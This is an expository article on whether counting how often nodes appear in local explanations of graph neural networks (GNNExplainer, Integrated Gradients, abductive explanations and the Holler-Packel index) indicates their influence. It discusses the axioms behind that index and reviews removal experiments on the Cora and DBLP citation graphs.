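# Ranking Nodes by How Often They Appear in Local Explanations of Graph Models

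## Local explanations of graph models and how they are counted

A graph is a set of nodes, some of them joined by edges, such as papers linked by citations or atoms linked by bonds. A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that computes a prediction for one node, or for a whole graph, by repeatedly combining each node's data with that of its neighbours. Researchers usually investigate what a GNN depends on by explaining one prediction at a time. They run an explainer, a method that picks out the nodes, edges or features that mattered for that prediction, and its output is called a local explanation. Some researchers explain many predictions, count how many of the explanations contain each node, and rank the nodes by that count.

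The ranking serves as a global explanation of the model. In *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023) distinguish local explanations, which cover the surroundings of one data point, from global ones, which cover patterns across the model's predictions. Counting combines many local explanations into a global one with little computation, but it discards information, and how much that matters depends on the model and the explainer.

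### What a prediction can depend on

*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019), which introduced one of the most influential explainers, describes three steps in each layer of a GNN. The layer computes messages between neighbouring nodes, pools the messages that arrive at each node, and updates the node's numbers from the pooled message and the old numbers.

Suppose edges link five papers in a row, P to Q, Q to R, R to S, and S to T. Each paper starts with some numbers that describe its text, and the model predicts its topic. In the first layer, P receives a message from Q, while Q receives messages from P and R. In the second layer, P receives another message from Q, whose numbers now include information from R. After two layers, the prediction for P therefore depends on the texts of P, Q and R, but not on those of S and T.

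In a graph model with L layers, a node's prediction uses data only from nodes at most L steps away, which make up its receptive field. Ying and colleagues base their explainer on the observation that this neighbourhood, with its edges and features, fully determines the prediction. An explainer needs to search only this neighbourhood, so a node outside it cannot appear in the explanation.

Models that label whole graphs also pool the final numbers of all the nodes, so every node can affect the prediction and the explanation need not be connected. Each prediction also has its own graph, which matters more for counting. R is the same paper in every explanation when a model labels papers in a citation network, but the third atom of one molecule has no natural counterpart in the next. Some collections of graphs do share their nodes. *Counterfactual Graphs for Explainable Classification of Brain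 Networks* (2021) uses brain graphs that all have the same 116 regions, and ranks the regions by adding up counters over many explanations.

### GNNExplainer: fitting a mask

GNNExplainer searches for a small part of the receptive field that is enough, by itself, to reproduce the prediction. Formally, it looks for the subgraph G′, with node features X′, that maximises the mutual information

MI(Y, (G′, X′)) = H(Y) − H(Y | G′, X′),

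where Y is the predicted label and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The trained model does not change during the search, so H(Y) is a constant. Maximising the expression therefore means minimising the uncertainty that remains when the model receives only G′.

Trying every subgraph is impractical, since twenty edges already give more than a million. GNNExplainer instead fits a mask, which gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1, starting from random values. It runs the model with every edge scaled by its weight and computes a loss. The main term of the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model now gives to the original label. The loss also includes a size penalty, which is a small coefficient α times the sum of the weights, and usually a term that pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. A larger α gives smaller explanations. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights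 to reduce the loss. In the original paper, this takes 100 to 300 rounds, with α set to 0.005. The *torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.GNNExplainer* page in the documentation for PyTorch Geometric, a standard GNN library, suggests adjusting the coefficient according to the average number of edges per node.

At this point every edge has a weight, and a cut-off determines which edges the explanation includes. Ying and colleagues use the highest threshold that leaves an explanation of at least a chosen size, then keep the connected piece that contains the node being explained. They set the size to 10 on real data. On synthetic graphs, where they had planted the correct explanation, they set it to the size of that explanation. Other users choose differently, and PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.explain* offers both a fixed threshold and a rule that keeps the top k elements.

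GNNExplainer's edge rankings can depend strongly on its random start. In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) restarted the explainer on the same graphs and often got rankings that correlated only weakly. In a separate pilot, they could not certify that the rankings had settled even after 1,600 rounds of fitting.

In *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, He, Mishne and colleagues (2025) partly explain what the mask measures when the fit works. They take a GNN with a single linear layer that sums its messages and chooses between two labels. For this model, they prove that the ideal GNNExplainer solution keeps exactly those neighbours whose contribution to the predicted label is positive. Suppose three neighbours contribute 2, 0.1 and −1 to a paper's score, and the size penalty is 0.005. The mask keeps the first two at full weight, since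 even the contribution of 0.1 outweighs the penalty, and drops the third. Yet removing the third neighbour would change the score by 1, ten times as much as removing the second. The mask records the direction of a contribution but mostly ignores its size, and it does not distinguish a neighbour that counts against the label from one that is irrelevant.

For deeper models, the theorem requires the output to either rise or fall throughout as an edge's weight goes from 0 to 1. The best weight is 1 if the output rises and 0 if it falls. He, Mishne and colleagues compared real masks with the simple rule "keep every edge with a positive gradient", using cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. The similarity was 0.998 on a one-layer task, where the model decided whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours, and 0.85 on a four-layer task about the spread of an infection. On real data,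 the condition held for most edges when the model labelled nodes. When it labelled whole graphs, almost every edge's gradient changed sign somewhere between 0 and 1, though the masks still resembled the rule to some extent. The proofs mostly concern linear models and treat one edge at a time, so they reveal little about edges that matter only in combination. But for node labels, they suggest that a GNNExplainer count is roughly the number of predictions in which a node pushed the model toward the answer it gave.

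### Integrated Gradients: adding up small changes

Integrated Gradients fits nothing. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* as a way to split a model's output among its inputs. The starting point is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. By itself the gradient can mislead, because the output may have levelled off. If f(x) is the smaller of x and 1, then raising x from 0 to 2 lifts the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero. Integrated Gradients avoids this by choosing a neutral baseline x′, moving in a straight line from x′ to the actual input x, and adding up the gradients on the way:

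IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫ ∂F/∂x(i) dα, with the gradient taken at x′ + α(x − x′) and α running from 0 to 1.

The resulting scores, or attributions, add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. A computer approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough. Comparing the total of the scores with F(x) − F(x′) helps check whether the steps were fine enough. They also proved that among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, only the straight-line method always gives equal credit to inputs with identical roles. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that proofs of this kind fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

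On a graph, the inputs can be the edges. *Beyond Spectral Graph Theory* (Arike, 2024), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, ranks nodes by frequency. Its baseline is the same graph with all edge weights set to zero, and it raises the weights together to 1, so the factor in front of the integral is 1 and drops out. A node enters the explanation when a selected edge touches it. *A Graph Based Neural Network Approach to Immune Profiling* (2022) instead aggregates the scores of all the edges at a node, and *WOMBAT* (2026) skips the edges and scores the nodes' own features against a baseline of zeros. These methods may produce different explanations, so researchers should state which one they used when they report a count.

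Two small cases show that edges can have the same score even when removing them has different effects. In the first, the output is the product of two edge weights, w₁w₂, so it is 1 when both edges are present and 0 when either is missing. Along the path each gradient equals α, and each edge scores ½. In the second, either edge suffices, and the output is w₁ + w₂ − w₁w₂. Each gradient equals 1 − α, and each edge again scores ½. When both edges are present, removing one changes the output from 1 to 0 in the first case but leaves it at 1 in the second.

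The first case extends to longer chains. If k edges in a row are all necessary, each scores only 1/k, and a cut-off may discard all of them and keep a weaker but more direct connection. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020) makes a similar point about GNNs with several layers, where Integrated Gradients systematically underestimates information that must travel through many edges. It also warns that a baseline without edges changes the number of edges at each node, which some models use in their calculations.

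### Frequency count and selection rate

Let E(i) be the set of nodes in explanation i. The frequency count of a node v is

c(v) = the number of explanations i for which v is in E(i).

The selection rate of a node v is the number of explanations that include v divided by the number that could have included it. For a model that labels nodes, the denominator is the number of explained nodes whose receptive fields contain v.

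The two can disagree even on the five papers in a row. Suppose the model has two layers, and the explainer returns {P, Q, R} for P, {Q, R} for Q, {R, S, T} for R, {R, S, T} for S and {S, T} for T.

| Paper | Frequency count | Explanations it could have appeared in | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Q | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| R | 4 | 5 | 0.80 |
| S | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| T | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |

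R ranks first by frequency count, with S and T tied for second, but T ranks first by selection rate. R is in the middle of the row, within two steps of every paper, so it could appear in five explanations. T is at the end and could appear in only three, but it appeared in all of them. These counts, like Arike's, include each paper's appearance in its own explanation. Excluding those appearances lowers every count by one but doesn't change which paper ranks first on either measure.

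Which ranking is better depends on the question. If the question is how much the outputs across the whole network would change without R, the ranking should not correct for R's central position, because that position is part of why R can matter. The rate comes closer to showing whether the model uses a paper when it is available, but it is the less reliable of the two rankings, since T's perfect score is based on three explanations, one of them for T itself.

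### From "often named" to "influential"

These rankings are interesting because of the inference that removing nodes that often appear in explanations would change the model's outputs a lot. Arike states this as a hypothesis to test. If a model relies heavily on the elements that explanations pick out, one might expect changes to those elements to disturb its outputs most.

A node's influence here is the size of the change in each of the model's outputs when someone removes or alters the node, summed over predictions. The frequency count replaces each term in that sum with a 1 or a 0. The influence it stands in for also depends on what removal means. If a node averages the messages from three neighbours, deleting two of the edges and recomputing the average gives the remaining message a weight of 1, whereas setting the two messages to zero but keeping their edges leaves its weight at ⅓. Di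 Mauro and colleagues built one Integrated Gradients ranking of edges for each meaning and tested both rankings under both kinds of removal. The two kinds are equivalent for GNNs that simply sum their messages. For the other models, in nine of the eleven combinations of model and dataset they could assess, each ranking produced the larger change in output under the kind of removal used to build it.

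Once the kind of removal is settled, the step from frequency to influence still rests on six assumptions.

1. The explanations are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model actually used. If an explainer leaves out neighbours that counted against the predicted label, the count leaves them out too, however many predictions it covers.

2. The cut-off does not decide the result. A node that comes eleventh in every explanation has a count of zero if the explainer keeps ten nodes, and the highest possible count if it keeps eleven.

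3. The nodes had equal opportunity to appear. In the row of papers R had five chances and P three. Real networks also contain hubs, nodes with very many edges, and a high count may reflect little more than a node's degree, the number of edges it has.

4. The explained predictions are representative of those the conclusion is about. For *NuGraph2 with Explainability* (2025), researchers picked out "interesting" failures of their model so that they could inspect each explanation by eye. That is a sensible way to look for bugs, but counts over such a sample would describe the failures.

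5. Contributions do not substitute for one another. When either of two nodes would do, both can appear in every explanation although the model can spare either one, or the explainer can settle on one of them more or less arbitrarily. The researchers behind *NuGraph2 with Explainability* suspect that redundant edges are the reason mask-based methods struggled on their graphs. Dividing credit among interchangeable members is an old problem in voting theory, where power indices address it.

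6. A node means the same thing in every instance. This is true of a paper in one citation network and of a brain region in a shared atlas. It is not true of atoms in different molecules, and even within a single graph it fails if the aim is to describe a typical neighbourhood for a class of nodes. Ying and colleagues therefore match each explanation to a reference explanation before they combine them, and then take a median so that odd cases carry little weight.

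The second and third are fairly easy to check, by varying the cut-off and by counting opportunities. Checking the first and fifth requires intervening on the model.

None of the six concerns the world outside the model. A model of disease genes may depend on a gene because databases record many links for it, even if the gene plays no part in the disease. PyTorch Geometric lets users request an explanation of the "model" or of the "phenomenon", but both calculations run through the trained model. The explainer fits its mask to the model's own output for the first and to the true label for the second. Di Mauro and colleagues point out that a large change in output when an edge is removed shows that the model is sensitive to that edge, but does not by itself establish a causal effect in the process that produced the data. Finding out whether the gene matters to the disease takes experiments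 on cells or patients.

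## What a count measures when every minimal explanation is known

Two of the six assumptions would hold by construction if a program could list every minimal group of inputs that guarantees one prediction. Each explanation would be faithful, and nobody would have to choose a cut-off. If the count still disagrees with influence in this ideal case, better explainers will not remove the disagreement.

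Computer scientists call such a group an abductive explanation. For a model f and an input x, it is a set S of features whose values in x are enough to fix the output, so f(y) = f(x) for every y that agrees with x on S. No smaller set inside S has this property. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) gives a version for graphs, in which a subgraph explains a label if the label stays the same when any or all of the rest of the graph is removed, and no smaller part of the subgraph has this property.

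A model with four inputs, A, B, C and D, each present or absent, is enough to show what can go wrong. The output is on if A is present, or if B is present with C or D. In this example all four are present, so the output is on. The abductive explanations are {A}, {B, C} and {B, D}. The set {A, B} also guarantees the output, but it isn't minimal because A alone is enough.

For real graphs, listing every minimal explanation is usually impractical because there are too many subgraphs to check, as *Prime Implicant Explanations for Reaction Feasibility Prediction* (2025) points out.

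### The Holler-Packel index and its axioms

Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, propose several ways to turn the list into one score per feature. The simplest is the Holler-Packel index, which is the number of abductive explanations that contain the feature. If M(i) is the set of explanations containing feature i, the index is

η(i) = |M(i)|.

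B scores 2, and A, C and D score 1 each. The index comes from voting theory, where an explanation corresponds to a minimal group of voters able to pass a motion. In *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023) independently proposed the same count divided by the total number of explanations, which they call formal feature attribution. It gives B 2/3 and the others 1/3 each, so the ranking within one prediction is the same.

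Biradar and colleagues justify the index with four axioms.

1. Minimal Monotonicity. Compare a feature's scores in two cases, each with its own model and input. If every explanation that contains the feature in the first case is also an explanation in the second, its score in the second must be at least as high. If the two collections are identical, the scores must be equal.

2. Symmetry. Reordering the features does not change their scores.

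3. Null Feature. A feature that appears in no explanation scores 0.

4. Efficiency. The scores add up to a specified total. For this index the total is the sum of |M(i)| over all features, which is 5 in the example.

They prove that the Holler-Packel index is the only score computed from abductive explanations that satisfies all four. The proof builds up from cases with fewer explanations. If a model's only explanation is {B, C}, A and D score 0 by Null Feature, and B and C score the same by Symmetry. The required total is 2, so B and C get 1 each. Adding {B, D} doesn't change C's explanations, so C stays at 1 by Monotonicity. D also scores 1, by the same argument starting from {B, D}. The total is now 4, which leaves 2 for B. Adding {A} doesn't change B's explanations, so B stays at 2.

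The ranking of A and B depends on the specified total. If the total is instead the number of explanations, the same steps give B and C ½ each in the first model, and B scores 2 − ½ − ½ = 1 in the second. This is the Deegan-Packel index, in which each explanation S contributes 1/|S| to each of its members. A and B then tie at 1. If the total is the sum of 1/|S| over all explanations, each explanation contributes 1/|S|² to each of its members, so A scores 1 and B scores ½.

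So the first three axioms allow B to rank above, level with or below A. Only the fourth puts B first, and its total is itself a sum of counts, so the theorem gives little independent reason to count. Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick (2021), in *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens*, had already conceded that a total of this kind is "not intuitively obvious", and that changing it alone turns one index into the other. The problem is common in voting theory. Kurz (2018), in *Which criteria qualify power indices for applications?*, remarks that most such characterisations contain one axiom that looks constructed for the purpose.

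Biradar and colleagues' third score, the responsibility index, is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains the feature, so the number of explanations doesn't affect it. Symmetry and Null Feature still apply, but three new axioms replace the other two. If one feature's smallest explanation is smaller than another's, the first feature must not score lower. If the only explanation containing a feature is that feature alone, the feature must score 1. When several features are merged into one, the merged feature must not score more than the sum of their separate scores.

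| Input | Holler-Packel | Formal feature attribution | Deegan-Packel | Responsibility | Settings of the other inputs in which it changes the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 5 of 8 |
| B | 2 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 3 of 8 |
| C | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 of 8 |
| D | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 of 8 |

### Where the count and the model's behaviour part

The last column of the table shows how often each input changes the output across the eight ways the other three can be present or absent. A changes the output in five settings, the four without B and the one with B but neither C nor D. B changes it in the three settings where A is absent and C or D is present. Up to scaling, this column is the Banzhaf index, another measure from voting theory.

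*The cost of getting local monotonicity* (Freixas and Kurz, 2014) distinguishes the Banzhaf index, which counts every sufficient set in which a member is decisive, from the Holler-Packel index, which counts only the minimal ones. In {A, C}, for instance, A is decisive and C is spare, so the set adds to A's Banzhaf score but not to its count. A is at least as useful as B in every combination, since A can turn the output on wherever B can. Freixas and Kurz call this dominance, and the count can rank the dominated member first. They also prove that this cannot happen when all the minimal sets have the same size and any two members can be compared by dominance. The example does not meet the size condition, because {A} has one member and the other two minimal sets have two.

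If B has ten partners that can replace one another instead of two, its count rises to 10 while A's stays at 1. Yet A still changes the output slightly more often than B, in 1,025 of 2,048 settings compared with 1,023. B's lead in the count grows because its partners are interchangeable, even though B does not affect the output more often than A.

Some of the extra explanations may not be distinct reasons. If C and D always agree, {B, C} and {B, D} describe the same circumstance. Cooper and Amgoud (2024) show in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* that ignoring such constraints between features can greatly increase the number of redundant explanations. Under this constraint, the inputs other than A have four possible settings, and changing A changes the output in three of them. The inputs other than B also have four possible settings, and changing B changes the output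 in one.

Removing any single input from the full set leaves the output on, so all four inputs have zero influence as measured by single-node removal, including B, which has the top count. Turning the output off requires removing A and B together, or A, C and D together. These minimal changes are also called contrastive explanations. Counting them gives A a score of 2 and the others 1, which puts A above B. Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick applied the Holler-Packel index to minimal changes of this kind, so the same index ranks A first under their 2021 definition and B first under the 2023 one.

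Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, use a mirror image of this example to prove that the Holler-Packel, Deegan-Packel and responsibility rankings can all depend on which kind of explanation one uses. The Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices do not depend on this choice. The Shapley-Shubik index averages a member's decisiveness over all the orders in which members could join, which gives A, B, C and D scores of 7/12, 3/12, 1/12 and 1/12. Létoffé and colleagues also object to the count directly, because if the explanations are {1}, {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5, 7}, features 2 to 5 each appear twice and outrank feature 1, even though feature 1 alone guarantees the prediction. The responsibility index has the opposite fault, since a feature in a single explanation of size two can outrank one that appears in about ten explanations of size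 three.

The count has a rationale in politics, because politicians may well avoid sharing the spoils with partners they don't need. *Complementary cooperation, minimal winning coalitions, and power indices* (2009) describes the Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices as assuming that only minimal winning coalitions form, whereas the Banzhaf index treats all coalitions as equally likely. The political rationale does not apply to a model's inputs, because they don't bargain and all four are present at once in the example. Kurz still thinks the index is reasonable and accepts that its odd rankings might help detect special kinds of games, but he has seen no convincing account of what they would help detect.

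Explainability researchers still disagree about how to measure an input's influence. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) uses formal feature attribution and calls it an "unbiased" measure, while Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, favour Shapley values built on the logical definition of an explanation. If influence means how often an input can change the output, the example supports the Shapley approach. The count instead measures how many distinct minimal ways of guaranteeing the output involve a given input.

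### What the experiments can and cannot decide

Biradar and colleagues tested their indices on models built to hide a bias from LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that score features by running a model on altered copies of an input. Each model first classifies an input as real or artificial. If the input looks real, the model predicts from one sensitive feature alone, which is race for Compas, a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants, and gender for German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. If the input looks artificial, as many of the altered copies do, the model uses harmless features instead.

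On Compas, with two harmless features, LIME never ranked race first, while the Holler-Packel index did in 84.5% of test cases. Against the model designed to fool SHAP, SHAP ranked race first in 41.6% of cases and Holler-Packel in 86.7%. The index's results were stable over ten random seeds, averaging 83% and 84% with standard deviations of one and two percentage points.

For German Credit, the main text reports that the indices ranked gender first in more than 87% of cases under both attacks, but the appendix gives lower figures for Holler-Packel. Its ten-seed averages are 53% under the LIME attack and 18% under the SHAP attack, with standard deviations of 39 and 23 points. Under the SHAP attack, the index still did better than SHAP itself, which ranked gender first in only 2% of cases, but it missed the bias most of the time.

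Even the Compas results do not show that counting is better than the alternatives. The Deegan-Packel index matched Holler-Packel on both figures, putting race first in 84.5% and 86.7% of cases. The responsibility index put race first in 92.1% and 94.6%, but it allows many ties, and each harmless feature also took or shared first place in about 60% of cases. The indices differ most when features can substitute for one another, which is rarely possible in a model that relies on one feature for nearly all its predictions.

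Yu and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP with exact formal feature attribution (FFA) on eleven tabular datasets, using ensembles of small decision trees. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The averages ranged from −0.36 to 0.22 for LIME and from −0.39 to 0.27 for SHAP. This shows that the methods measure different things, but it counts against LIME and SHAP only "if we agree that FFA is a correct measure", as Yu and colleagues write. They also tried a version of FFA that weights each explanation by 1/|S|, as Deegan-Packel does, and found almost identical values after rescaling. Reversals like that of A and B may therefore be uncommon in data of this kind.

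An incomplete list can still give a useful approximation of the exact ranking. On images of 100 pixels, the ranking from a ten-second search had a tau of 0.49 to 0.58 with the exact one, and searching for twenty minutes raised it to between 0.80 and 0.92.

### Pooling counts over many predictions

The Holler-Packel index counts many explanations of one prediction, whereas a frequency count usually takes one explanation from each of many predictions, as with GNNExplainer. The frequency count therefore depends on which explanation the explainer returns. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) describes an explainer for linear models that always returns an abductive explanation of the smallest possible size. Over 100 predictions like the one in the example, an explainer with that rule would always return {A}, so A would score 100 and B zero. For the same model, an explainer that picked one of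 the three sets at random would name B about 67 times and A about 33.

Complete lists would remove this problem but raise the question of how much weight to give each prediction. Suppose ten predictions each have the single explanation {X}, and an eleventh has twenty explanations, each pairing Y with a different partner. Adding up Holler-Packel counts gives X 10 and Y 20, while adding up formal feature attributions gives X 10 and Y 1. The axioms constrain the scores for each prediction but do not determine how to combine those scores across predictions.

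Biradar and colleagues prove that no score can satisfy the first three axioms and also give every prediction a total weight of 1. If {1, 2} is the only explanation, features 1 and 2 must get ½ each. If {3, 4} is then added, Monotonicity requires those scores to stay the same, features 3 and 4 also get ½ each, and the total is 2. Formal feature attribution avoids favouring predictions with many explanations by giving up Monotonicity. A new explanation without X lowers X's share, even though X's own explanations are unchanged.

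A feature's role can also differ from one prediction to the next. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) describes a loan model in which income is an adequate explanation for one applicant but has little relevance overall, because outcomes depend on combinations of features. In the four-input model, when all four inputs are present, B has a count of 2 and removing it does not change the output. When only B and C are present, the sole explanation is {B, C}, so B's count falls to 1, but removing B now turns the output off.

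## Citation networks: does removing frequently counted nodes change the model's output?

A model with four inputs shows that a frequency count can mislead, but not how often it does on real data. Arike tested the inference directly on trained GNNs by comparing how much the outputs changed when he deleted high-count nodes and when he deleted low-count nodes.

The research concerned stability, meaning how little a model's outputs change when the graph changes. Earlier work on stability relied on spectral graph theory, which analyses a graph through the eigenvalues of its matrices and does not suit every kind of GNN. Explainers run on most GNNs. If the nodes that appear most often in their explanations were also the ones whose removal changes the output most, explainers could help where spectral methods don't apply.

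### The experiment

Arike's algorithm has six steps.

1. Train a GNN to label the nodes of a graph.
2. Run an explainer on the prediction for every node.
3. Count the explanations in which each node appears.
4. Sort the nodes by count and divide them into ten groups of equal size.
5. Draw ten random samples from each group. Each sample contains half of the group, which is 5% of all the nodes.
6. For each sample, delete its nodes and their edges from the original graph, run the same trained model on the rest, and measure how far the outputs moved.

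The measure in the last step is the root relative mean squared error,

Δy = √( Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ yᵢ² ),

where yᵢ is one raw output on the original graph and ŷᵢ is the same output on the altered graph. Raw outputs are the scores for each class before the model turns them into probabilities. The sums cover only nodes that are in both graphs. If a paper's two scores go from 2 and 1 to 3 and 2, Δy is √(2/5), or about 0.63. The probabilities stay the same, because they depend only on the difference between the scores. A large Δy therefore doesn't imply that any predicted label changed.

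Arike used two graphs. The first, Cora, has 2,708 papers in seven classes and 5,429 citation links between them. He built the second from DBLP, a computer science bibliography, by joining authors who had written papers together and weighting each edge by how many they had written. It has 4,057 authors in four classes and 3,528 edges.

Arike trained two models on each graph. One was a graph convolutional network (GCN), which weights messages by the degrees of the two nodes, and the other was a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Both had two layers and labelled about 81% of nodes correctly. The explainers were GNNExplainer, with cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.3, and Integrated Gradients, with cut-offs of 0.0001 and 0.003. He chose the cut-offs by trial, so that both gave explanations of reasonable size but substantially different contents. With two graphs,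 this made 16 combinations of graph, model, explainer and cut-off.

### Nodes and edges gave opposite results

As Arike had predicted, removing samples of nodes from groups with higher counts changed the model's outputs more. The cut-off made little difference. He fitted a straight line to the results for each of the 16 combinations, and every line had a p-value of about 0.012 or less.

Arike then counted how many explanations contained each edge, grouped the edges in the same way and removed 5% of them at a time. This time the trend was reversed, and removing rarely counted edges changed the outputs most. The statistical evidence was weaker, as only 7 of the 16 lines had a p-value below 0.05. Arike attributes this to fitting straight lines when some of the curves were L-shaped. That may be right for some combinations, but none of the four lines for the GCN on Cora had a p-value below 0.05.

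In a third experiment, he changed the weights of 5% of the edges in the DBLP graph. He drew each new weight at random from within 10 of the old one, dropped any minus sign, and rescaled the new weights so that their overall size stayed the same. For two authors with one joint paper, the new weight could be anything from 0 to 11 before rescaling.

| What changed | Graph | Lines with p below 0.05 | Range of p-values |
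|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes removed | Cora | 8 of 8 | 0.00000025 to 0.0008 |
| Nodes removed | DBLP | 8 of 8 | 0.0009 to 0.012 |
| Edges removed | Cora | 2 of 8 | 0.0004 to 0.87 |
| Edges removed | DBLP | 5 of 8 | 0.0002 to 0.997 |
| Edge weights altered | DBLP | 2 of 8 | 0.019 to 0.69 |

The results for weights were closer to those for edge removal than to those for node removal, but they depended heavily on the cut-off. Both results below 0.05 came from the GCN with the lower cut-offs. The GAT's output hardly changed. This may be because the attention formula in the thesis contains no edge weights, although Arike also reports that adding weights raised the GAT's accuracy by 0.37 percentage points.

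### Why rarely counted edges mattered more

Arike first suspected that isolated nodes caused the trend. Many rarely counted edges lead to nodes with only one or two edges, and a node that loses its last edge receives no messages from neighbours. He gives three reasons to think this isn't the full explanation. Raising the cut-off eliminated most edges at low-degree nodes from the explanations, yet the trend remained. Forbidding any removal that would isolate a node weakened the trend but didn't reverse it. Altering weights isolates no nodes, yet it gave similar results.

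He then counted connected components, the separate pieces of a graph. Removing rarely counted edges created many more components, and their number closely tracked the change in outputs at both cut-offs. Arike suggests that fragmentation cuts small neighbourhoods off from useful signals nearby, but leaves a rigorous test to future work. In his poster, he is more definite and calls the increase in components "the reason" for the result.

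The number of components can't be the cause by itself, because a two-layer model's output for a paper depends only on papers within two steps of it. Suppose 100 papers form a ring and another 100 form a chain. Cutting one edge leaves the ring in one piece but splits the chain in two. If the chain is cut near the middle, the papers beside the cut lose the same inputs as the papers beside the cut in the ring.

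The degrees of an edge's two endpoints offer a more direct explanation. A GCN multiplies the message between nodes u and v by 1/√((d(u)+1)(d(v)+1)), where d is degree, and multiplies node u's own data by 1/(d(u)+1). In *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks under Edge Rewiring*, Kenlay, Thanou and Dong (2020) show that adding or deleting an edge between two low-degree nodes always changes these multipliers a lot. They also prove that a GCN is stable when edges between high-degree nodes are rewired, provided that every node keeps its degree and the changes are not concentrated around one node.

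In each layer, the model multiplies a paper's own data by ½ if the paper has one citation link, and by 1 if that link is removed. Over two layers, removing the link makes the part of the paper's scores that comes from its own text grow roughly fourfold, from ½ × ½ to 1. If a paper with two links loses one, the multiplier goes from ⅓ to ½, and the same part grows by a factor of about 2.25. For a paper with 99 links that loses one, the growth is about 2%. These figures fit Arike's finding that a ban on isolating nodes weakened the trend without reversing it. In the GAT, the attention weights at each node must add up to 1, so removing one neighbour also raises the weights of the rest.

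The same mechanism could explain the results for nodes. Deleting a hub removes a link from each of its neighbours, some of which have few other links. Deleting a paper with one link has little measured effect, because Δy excludes the deleted paper itself. But deleting only the link leaves the paper in the graph, so Δy includes the large change in the model's output for that paper.

The formula for Δy amplifies this difference because it squares each change. One output that moves by 1 adds 1 to the sum, while fifty outputs that each move by 0.02 add only 0.02, although their total movement is the same. An edge between two hubs may appear in dozens of explanations and shift each prediction slightly, while a small paper's only edge appears in very few and shifts one prediction greatly. The edge between hubs then ranks higher by frequency even though it has a smaller Δy.

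The explainer and the removal test may also measure different things. Di Mauro and colleagues point out that PyTorch Geometric's GNNExplainer scales messages without changing the multipliers, whereas Arike deleted the edges. Using fixed GNNExplainer rankings of edges, they compared the effects of silencing and deleting the top edges. The effects on the main output differed clearly in seven of eleven combinations of model and dataset, but not always in the same direction. Their models label whole graphs, so the result may not apply exactly here. Arike's node removals involve the same mismatch but still gave the expected trend, so the mismatch can't fully explain the reversal.

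### What ten groups can show

Each sample from Cora removes about 135 papers at once. Unlike removing papers one at a time, this can reveal the importance of papers that substitute for one another. But it shows only that frequently counted papers matter more as a group, and gives little evidence about any particular paper.

Grouping papers can make a weak relationship look strong. Suppose the correlation between count and influence across individual papers is only 0.2, and the effects of removing several papers add up. Averaging over the 271 papers in each group cancels most of the unrelated variation, so the correlation across the ten groups could still exceed 0.9. A user who wants the ten most influential papers would learn little from such a trend.

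The p-values also understate the uncertainty. Each of the ten samples from a group is a random half of that group, so any two samples share, on average, half their members. The 16 lines for node removal come from only four trained models, one for each pairing of graph and architecture, and Arike trained all four with the same random seed. His results therefore don't show how much the trends would vary if he trained the models again.

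In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) trained three kinds of GNN to classify random graphs by type, using features such as each node's degree and the number of links among its neighbours. The models classified the graphs perfectly, but the features that GNNExplainer marked as important varied substantially with the random seed, the architecture and the model's settings. This gives some reason to worry that node counts also depend on the particular trained model. However, these scores are for features, not nodes, and a count over thousands of explanations may average out some of the variation. Arike's node trends also held across both architectures, so it is unlikely that one odd training run produced them.

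### Measuring influence one node at a time

It is also possible to skip the explanations and measure influence directly. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Inference of Removal-Based Node Influence*, define the influence of node r as

F(r) = Σ ‖g(G)ᵢ − g(G₋ᵣ)ᵢ‖₁, summed over every node i except r,

where g(G)ᵢ is the set of class probabilities for node i, G₋ᵣ is the graph without r and its edges, and the double bars mean adding up the absolute changes across classes. Because the formula uses probabilities, it ignores shifts in the raw scores that leave the prediction alone. It also doesn't square the changes, so many small ones count as much as one large one of the same total size.

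The obvious way to compute F is to delete each node in turn and rerun the model. On Cora this requires 2,708 runs, one per node, which took Li and colleagues 41 seconds for a GCN and 42 seconds for a GAT. Arike's GNNExplainer counts needed 100 rounds of fitting per node, or about 270,000 rounds, each with a forward run and a gradient calculation. On a graph of this size, the frequency count is therefore a substitute that takes more computation than measuring F exactly.

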